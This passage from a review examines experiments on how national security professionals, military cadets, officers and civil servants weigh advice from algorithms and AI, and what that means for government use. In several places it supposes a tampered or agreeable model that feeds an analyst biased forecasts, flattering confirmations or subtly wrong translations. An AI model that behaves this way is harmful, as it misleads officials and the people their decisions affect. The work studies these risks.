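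An expert may also act on advice that she doesn't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Similarly, an analyst who doubts her model's prediction of a collapse may still recommend evacuating the embassy, because if she ignores the model and it turns out to be right, she will have to explain why.

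## How do cadets, security professionals and civil servants treat machine advice?

Most research on experts and bad AI advice comes from medicine, but a few experiments have recruited people who work for governments or are training to. These participants mostly gave machine advice little weight, or no more weight than human advice.

Rejecting a machine's advice can be right or wrong, as two incidents from the 1980s show. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgment and correctly reported a malfunction instead. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified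 the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. How often officers overrule machines is therefore a poor measure of their judgment.

### Professionals who ignored forecasts

In the last of their 2019 experiments, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. A government employee sent the survey to email lists on national security, and most of the professionals who answered worked for the US government as staff or contractors. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts. After each estimate, they saw advice and could change their answer. The advice was the same for everyone, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

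The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening, and therefore a 20% chance of not happening. If it happens, her score is

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely certain forecast that turns out wrong scores 2, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. The table shows how the advice itself scored.

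| Forecast question | Advice | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No, it delivered 76,230 | 0.08 |
| Will the EU, an EU member or a North American country impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| Will the UK formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

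The advice on the photograph was also excellent, at 163 pounds for a person who weighed 164.

Laypeople gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the weight of 0.30 typical in such experiments. Laypeople were more accurate than the professionals when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it supposedly came from people. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals hurt their accuracy by ignoring useful advice.

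The advice was good or at least on the right side in three of the four tasks, so ignoring it reduced accuracy. Moving towards it helped anyone who started above 20% on Tesla or below 54% on the UK, but hurt anyone who started above 12% on sanctions. Because of that one bad forecast, the advice's average score across the three questions was 0.68, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A different set of questions could easily have changed which group was more accurate. The evidence that the professionals discounted advice is stronger, because it covers all four tasks and the difference between them and the laypeople was large (0.60 standard deviations).

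The quality of the advice also makes it hard to justify how little weight the professionals gave it. The forecasts came from a tournament with thousands of competitors, and an average of many people's forecasts usually deserves more than half the weight. But the professionals did not know the advice's track record, and those who read that it came from an algorithm did not know how the algorithm worked. The experiment also took place years before ChatGPT, when "an algorithm" would not have made them think of a system that could explain itself.

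Not all of them forecast for a living, either. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they averaged 3.7, compared with 2.3 for the laypeople. Their resistance may therefore have come from seniority, confidence or the habits of government work as much as from skill at forecasting.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had attended university.

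Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then read a one-line recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".

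The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all analysed trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

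The first two rows describe the same behaviour, and in both, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The percentages in the first row are lower because they include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The AI was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the percentages. The second row also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap.

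The 44.4% in the third row probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. Otherwise, if the AI was right in about half of the trials, cadets would have rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The number of trials also supports this interpretation. Four of the nine versions of each round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have had about 524 such trials. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out many trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

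The small difference between cadets and the public is therefore little evidence that they were equally averse to good advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep their own answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

### Were the cadets discerning or just firm?

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Their low error rate may therefore reflect a general reluctance to change their answers rather than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

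The cadets' response to the adviser's testing status is better evidence of discernment. They switched answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Among young members of the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets evidently used information about the adviser's reliability, while the young members of the public ignored it.

Knowing how well an adviser had been tested didn't help cadets in the experiment, because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. Trusting a tested system more is sensible in ordinary work, where testing usually finds faults, but it wouldn't help against a model altered to mislead people about a single ceasefire. The published percentages don't show whether cadets could tell which individual answers to reject. That would require separate figures for how often they switched when the AI contradicted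 them and was right, and when it contradicted them and was wrong.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to military training. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got only 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to advice of unknown quality, so the public may have had good reason to switch. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

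Timing could also matter, because the public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had seen chatbots make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that since 2022 identifying aircraft has become no easier or harder and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But they also attribute part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to new tools that appeared between the two surveys. The cadets were also mostly men (72%, compared with 43% of the public), and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

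Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* attributes the result to training. That is plausible, since West Point teaches all cadets about AI, but the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were about 23 years old and had not yet served as officers. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with mid- and late-career officers.

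### Does knowing about AI help?

The cadet study took its members of the public from a larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index, then estimated how likely people were to change their answers after AI advice.

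The estimate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They think people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

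The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on AI but not whether they were right to. The fall to 16% might mean better judgment or just greater stubbornness. A supplementary analysis suggests that knowledge of AI did improve judgment among people who had done badly in the practice rounds. When AI advice led them to correct a mistake or make a new one, the change was a correction about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot.

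The top end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of the index scores were below about 0.31, while the highest was close to 0.9. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The 16% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted.

Cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, compared with 0.25 for the young people in the comparison group. That would put the cadets past the peak, where reliance falls. But when Kahn and colleagues compared the two groups directly, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. They tested for a steady rise or fall, so they may have missed a curve that rises and then falls. Something else about the cadets, such as their skill at the task, may also have made them resistant.

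We can't tell from these results whether a short course would take a ministry's staff from wariness to overconfidence, because the researchers compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not teach anyone. People who know more about AI also differ in education, work and much else. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was took less advice from any source, so some of them may have been more confident in general.

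### Civil servants after a scandal

The largest experiment with civil servants comes from the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, had people imagine they sat on a school board. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants read a short evaluation by a personnel officer and saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

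The two sources of information conflicted by design. The teacher with the lowest score always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, and a different teacher had the worst evaluation. Participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation. The table shows how often they followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
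|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, but the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that none of the three studies shows automation bias.

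They use the term to mean following an algorithm more than an equally good human adviser. People who don't do this can still rely on both advisers too much or too little. Participants here may have relied on the scores too little. If a score really is 95% accurate, overruling it nine times out of ten looks like a mistake, although the written evaluations were evidence too. Because the teachers were imaginary, nobody can say which decision was right, so the experiment can't measure how well participants told good advice from bad.

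The civil servants also answered soon after a scandal involving a government algorithm. The Dutch tax authorities had used the algorithm, which considered nationality among other factors, to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments. Many of the families were of Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origin. The government resigned over the scandal in mid-January 2021, and the survey began on 2 February. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, about a third of the civil servants mentioned the case.

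Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains why the civil servants trusted the algorithm less. They cite the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms. These participants followed the algorithm's score 6.9% of the time and the consultants' 8.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figures imply that participants who did know followed the algorithm only about 4% of the time and the consultants 8% or 9%.

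That pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. With 498 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and people who follow news about algorithms may have been more sceptical before the scandal. Nobody had given civil servants the same task a year earlier, so the study can't separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of working in government. If the explanation is right, officials' distrust of machines depends partly on recent news and could fade as they forget the scandal or use systems that work well.

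People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a prejudice. In the second and third studies, the researchers sometimes gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname. Citizens of Dutch descent followed the low score in 12.3% of cases when the teacher had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This difference was just significant by a test that counts only effects in the predicted direction. It was about as large for consultants' scores as for the algorithm's, if not larger. Civil servants did the opposite, following the score in 5.0% of cases for the Moroccan name and 8.3% for the Dutch one. They may have learned from the scandal, or wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned programme.

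An analyst could show the same bias. If she already suspects that one side will break the ceasefire, she may accept a model's prediction that it will, even though she would question the same prediction about the other side.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also describe a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges' real decisions. In 2011, Kentucky began to require a risk assessment for each defendant before judges decided whom to release until trial. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and overrule similar scores for black defendants. The study compared court records from before and after the change, so other events could explain part of the pattern. It suggests that officials can return to their old habits after a new tool arrives. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, however, expect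 officials to defer more as they get used to systems that perform well.

### Soldiers and decisions to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the newest military study described here. It tested a realistic replica of an AI system used in military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

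Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

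In this experiment, distrusting the AI and avoiding harm to civilians both led to refusing the strike. Officers' distrust would be more dangerous if an AI advised against a strike, as the Vincennes case shows. Someone who distrusts machines might then overrule the AI and fire, even though caution about killing would favor following its advice.

More detail can help an officer check a recommendation, and according to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's advice. But a chatbot can supply as much detail as anyone wants, including false or selective detail. If soldiers stop distrusting a machine's advice once it comes with an explanation, their distrust may offer little protection against wrong advice that is fluently explained.

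An individual's distrust may also matter less than the rules she works under. Early press reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence in a target that commanders were willing to accept. An operator who distrusts the machine can't do much if her commanders order her to act on any target above that level.

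### What senior officers say they trust

The most senior participants in any of these studies were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The US military will choose its future generals and admirals from such officers. Lushenko surveyed them in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), using a conjoint experiment, which shows people many descriptions with randomly combined features to find out which features affect their answers.

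Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. They varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people had over it, how many civilians died and who regulated it. After each scenario, officers rated their trust in the AI, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

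Precision was one of the clearest influences on officers' trust in AI. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when it was not fully autonomous, when international rules governed its use, and when it was used to collect intelligence (0.68) rather than to carry out strikes.

These preferences are reasonable, but they could leave officers exposed to a biased adviser. A model that helps an analyst assess a ceasefire doesn't kill anyone and leaves the decision to people, two features that made officers more trusting. Like the cadets, the officers also responded to what they read about a system's quality. That description was true by definition in the survey, but in a ministry it would come from a supplier or a testing office, which might not know that someone had tampered with the model.

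The officers rated their trust in imaginary technologies but received no recommendations, so the survey can't show whether they would follow a system's advice or spot a bad recommendation. Lushenko wrote in an earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (2024), that service members generally question the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal rival. Yet in the 2026 paper, even the least precise systems scored above the middle of the trust scale. Officers can evidently doubt AI in general and still trust a particular system fairly well.

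Christopher Whyte, who teaches homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), came closer to observing how officials behave. His article *Bolts from the blue*, as summarised by the VCU Wilder School, reports two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had AI to help them decide, and some faced a crisis in which AI had the authority to make decisions itself.

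Participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI when it was only an aid. Whyte attributes the hesitation to combined uncertainty about what the technology could do, who was in command and who was morally responsible. He argues that exposure to a technology won't remove this uncertainty on its own.

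Officials may therefore be most alert to AI when it openly takes decisions away from them. They may be less cautious with an assistant that drafts assessments and answers questions, because it leaves them in charge. Still, we would also expect officials to behave normally with an AI aid if they ignored it or weighed its advice sensibly.

### Labels instead of conversations

None of the studies described here gave senior officials a conversational model that tried to persuade them. The security professionals saw a number, the cadets read one line and the civil servants saw a score. The cadets had no conversation with the adviser and could not ask it for reasons, although Defense One describes them as resisting a mistaken "chatbot". Even *Black Box Warfare*, published years after chatbots became common, tested a system for recommending targets.

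In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversation led students to abandon correct answers far more often than a one-line hint did. Most of the advice in the studies of officials resembled the hint. If conversation has a similar effect on officials, these studies greatly underestimate how much a persuasive model could influence them.

Officials might still be harder to persuade than students. The security professionals changed their forecasts less than laypeople did, and they might stick to their own estimates in a conversation too. But a chatbot's first reply can include detailed information, which removed the Israeli soldiers' preference for human sources, and a claim of thorough testing, which made the cadets nearly twice as likely to change their answers.

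A ministry could test this with old cases whose outcomes its staff don't know. Officials would make a forecast, then receive either a bare number from a model or a ten-minute conversation with it. The model would argue for the truth in half the cases and against it in the other half. Comparing how far officials changed their forecasts in each half would show whether they were discerning or just hard to persuade. Comparing the two formats would show how much of their resistance remained when the model argued its case.

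## Does government work make officials harder or easier to sway?

In nearly all experiments that gave officials machine advice, the advice was a score or a line of text. Research without AI covers more of what happens in a ministry. Political scientists and economists have had politicians, officers and civil servants interpret statistics, consult colleagues and justify decisions, and have often run the same experiments on the public.

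### The same experiments on elites and the public

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from 26 studies. In each study, ordinary people and elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers, took part in the same randomised experiment. Kertzer tested whether a treatment, such as a change in how a choice is described, affected the two groups differently. The effects differed significantly in 39 comparisons (24%), or in 19 (12%) after a correction for running so many tests.

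That is weaker evidence than it seems that officials react as everyone else does, because two groups that both ignore a treatment will also look alike. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that few of the treatments had moved either group. After they dropped 23 comparisons that weren't real political tests and pooled similar ones, only 28 treatments had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. The two groups responded differently to 43% of the treatments that moved the public and to 63% of those that moved elites.

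Those two percentages probably overstate the gap. Samples of elites are usually small, and an effect in a small sample often reaches significance because chance has exaggerated it. That also exaggerates the difference from the public. The analysis measures only the size of each difference, so it doesn't show which group moved further. It gives a reason not to apply results from the public to officials unchanged, but it doesn't show whether to adjust them up or down.

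Kertzer also compared the opinions of foreign policy leaders and the American public, using 1,504 matched questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. In 2016, the correlation between the two groups' opinions was only 0.38. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic characteristics, it was at least 0.76 in every survey. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the kind of people who get these jobs.

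### How sure are security officials?

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. They were attending four military colleges, which mostly teach officers who have reached the rank of colonel but also teach civilians from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, a much higher rate than in most surveys of elites. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Some gave their estimates in words instead of percentages.

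| Official's estimate | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored their estimates with a version of the Brier score that counts the squared error only once, so answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They knew something about the subjects, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out what they knew, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. The 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident.

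Brief training helped a little. Before taking the survey, randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier classes had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave more cautious answers. Even so, they would have done better on average by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

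These were quick answers to a questionnaire, and finished intelligence may be better. Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes's analysis of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. Either those analysts had different instincts or something about how their office worked curbed overconfidence.

Overconfidence should make an official discount advice. If the analyst and her model are equally accurate, the best weight on the model's advice is 0.5. If she believes her typical error is half its real size, she underestimates her error variance by a factor of four, and the same formula gives a weight of 0.2. The model's biased answer of 70% would then move her from 40% to 46% instead of 55%.

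But this protects whatever opinion she already holds, including one she got from the model. If she asks the model about an unfamiliar country before she has formed a view, she may become too sure of its answer and discount a colleague who tries to correct her.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chances that a claim they were asked about was true. Friedman asked half of them for the chances that Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a claim might be true than reasons why it might be false. An AI model that mentions that a ceasefire might collapse may therefore make a collapse seem more likely before it offers any evidence. Asking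 an analyst to divide 100% among several possible outcomes should help, because she then also has to consider that the ceasefire might hold.

### Evidence that suits the reader

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it suits one's existing view. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested for it among 954 Danish city councillors, most of them part-time politicians. In one experiment, councillors saw invented figures for two schools. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%, but the first had more satisfied parents, which is easier to notice at a glance.

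When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of councillors chose the right one. In other versions, one school was public and the other private, a distinction Danish politicians often argue about. A similar experiment used road maintenance companies. Councillors whose attitudes best fitted the figures were right 84% to 98% of the time. Those whose attitudes clashed most with the figures were right only 38% to 61% of the time. When they were wrong, they had accepted a careless reading that agreed with their politics. A biased model could exploit this by offering officials misreadings they would like to be true.

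Baekgaard and colleagues had expected more evidence to overcome the bias. In their third experiment, councillors compared two rehabilitation providers using one, three or five rows of figures, all pointing to the same provider. Prior attitudes had more influence with five rows than with one, but the difference was statistically clear only when the private provider was better. In the chatbot experiments, models that made more factual claims were usually more persuasive. The councillors, however, got only figures, with no partner to explain them or answer objections. The 1,006 members of the Danish public who took the same survey were biased to a similar degree.

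*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* provides a better measure of how much officials change their views. Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much programmes such as cash payments to poor families would raise school enrolment, and showed how sure they were by assigning probabilities to a range of results. They then saw the results of hypothetical studies and estimated again.

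The policymakers expected the largest effects. They were also more certain than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. Yet they revised their estimates towards the new results about as much as people recruited online did, while aid staff and researchers tended to revise theirs less. Confidence evidently does little to stop people from revising an estimate when they know little about the subject.

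Overall, participants gave more weight to results that were better than they expected than to worse ones, and too little weight to how precise a study was. Vivalt and Coville simulated how these biases would affect someone who read six typical studies. That person would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points when the evidence justified 4.1, and their range of plausible values would be 31% too narrow. The researchers found no significant differences in bias between policymakers and the other groups, but with so few policymakers they could have missed a moderate one.

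A model that contradicts an official therefore has to overcome both her certainty and her dislike of the conclusion. A model that agrees with her faces neither obstacle, and it can do harm by making her more confident in what she already believes. If her ministry withdraws its staff when the risk of collapse reaches 70%, and an agreeable model raises her estimate from 60% to 75%, she still thinks the ceasefire will probably fail, but her estimate is now high enough to trigger a withdrawal. Chatbots often support what their users already prefer, so this may be the more common danger.

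### Having to justify a decision

Officials have to explain their decisions to superiors, auditors or voters, which might make them more careful. Christensen and Moynihan tested this with Danish councillors and members of the public, some of whom had to justify their reading of figures like those in the school experiment. Having to justify themselves led both groups to put more effort into the figures, but it reduced the influence of prior attitudes among the public and increased it among the politicians.

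Perhaps politicians used the extra effort to defend the position they had been elected on. The researchers' results suggest that the job makes the difference, rather than the kind of person who goes into politics. If the kind of person explained the result, voters with a strong interest in politics should have behaved more like politicians. Instead, the benefit of having to justify an answer was found mainly among those voters.

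Most officials aren't elected, so an analyst might respond more like the public, and her minister more like the councillors. Participants in this experiment also couldn't ask a chatbot to write their justifications. If the analyst's model can write reasons for its own forecast, requiring her to explain why she followed the forecast may not make her think at all.

### Advice on live television

Laboratory studies of advice rarely involve more than a few dollars, and nobody watches. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analysed 49 contestants on a Norwegian game show who could win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000. Contestants estimated quantities such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and won a round if they came closer than the average viewer's guess. Three times in the show, they could get advice before settling on an answer: once from friends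 or family, once from celebrities in the studio, and once as the average guess from their home town.

Contestants gave this advice an average weight of 0.58, compared with 0.39 in a recent meta-analysis of mostly laboratory studies. They fully adopted it 22% of the time and fully rejected it 12%. They also saved it for when it mattered. The questions got no harder, but the share of contestants who asked for help rose from zero in the first round to about 85% in each of the last two.

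High stakes may explain why contestants relied so much on advice, but the show had no low-stakes version for comparison, and the amount of money at stake in the final round had no relation to how much weight they gave advice. Contestants may also have relied on advice because the questions were strange, and people who know they are guessing should listen to others. Politeness probably isn't the main reason, since contestants gave the home-town average about as much weight as advice from people standing next to them. The clearest lesson is about when people ask for advice. An official who seldom consults a model in routine work might turn to it in a crisis, when a biased answer would do the most damage.

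The advice also barely improved accuracy. On a 100-point scale, contestants missed by an average of 22 points after taking advice, and would have missed by 22 if they had ignored it. The advisers were about as accurate as the contestants, but combining their estimates cancelled out very little of the error because both had erred in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases, even though they had guessed separately and had no shared source to mislead them.

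### Groups and reviewers

In government, a forecast usually passes through several people before anyone acts on it. They are less likely to catch a mistake that they would have made themselves.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Kertzer and colleagues on biases that favour hawkish policies. The biases were taking bigger risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, seeing hostile intent behind a military incident, and thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Participants decided alone, in a group of equals, or in a group where advisers spoke and a leader decided. Neither kind of group significantly reduced the biases. The paper also cites an experiment by Wayne and colleagues in which groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's determination than individuals did, and revised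 it less when new information arrived.

Discussion sometimes helps. Vivalt and Coville mention a 2019 experiment in which it improved how development professionals interpreted evidence. According to the research Friedman reviews, groups do best when their members hold different views and may become more extreme when they think alike. Like-minded officials who meet could therefore reinforce a model's biased suggestion that fits their beliefs and reject a good one that doesn't.

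A shared model can make people think alike even if they started with different views. Suppose three people review the analyst's memo, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a misleading claim. If they work independently, the claim gets past all three only 22% of the time (0.6³). If each of them asks the model that produced the claim whether it is sound, and accepts the answer, the claim gets through every time. The memo would still carry three signatures, and the minister couldn't tell that nobody had really reviewed it.

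Using models from different companies would help less than it seems, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors. At that level, averaging five models' forecasts would remove only 18% of the error variance, compared with 40% if the correlation were 0.5.

The errors that models share may also be ones that officials make. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a commentary by a member of the Foreign Service Journal's editorial board, describes tests in which CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave leading models 400 diplomatic crisis scenarios and found a systematic bias towards escalation. Models differ, and Zhu and colleagues cite research that places GPT-4o among the more restrained ones. But a group of hawkish officials would struggle to notice this bias in their model.

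Kahn, who worked on the cadet experiment, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that putting a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard by itself. Pilots taking off from American aircraft carriers, for example, are told to keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make crashes more likely. This works because the system has been tested and there is a clear rule about when to intervene. Kahn thinks armed forces could manage AI better than companies do, because they can test their systems thoroughly and control how their people train and work.

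That is plausible for a flight computer, which does the same thing at every launch. A model that answers open questions about foreign governments is much harder to test, and somebody still has to know enough to recognise a bad answer. The fp21 commentary raises the concern that the US State Department will sideline the people who can do this, because their knowledge of past events looks easiest to replace with a chatbot. It says this is already happening but gives no examples.

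### What officials use models for

How much this matters depends on what officials ask models to do. More than a quarter of American federal policymakers and senior staff in the 2026 survey said AI informs their perspective on a topic. Armed forces use it for more specific tasks. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, cites a February Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, uses Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and run simulations. The report doesn't cover how often officers overrule Claude or who checks its work.

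An expert the magazine interviewed expects AI to make defence attachés, political officers and arms-control diplomats overestimate how much information they have and how accurate it is. The expert also warns against relying on language models for translation and summaries, because meaning can get lost and somebody could tamper with the tool to cause misunderstandings.

Officials may scrutinise translations and summaries less than forecasts because translating and summarising are routine work. An analyst can disagree with a model's prediction that a ceasefire will collapse. But if the model translates a rebel commander's "we may have to reconsider" as "we will have to reconsider", she sees no prediction to dispute, and she and every colleague who reads the translation will base their opinions on the error.
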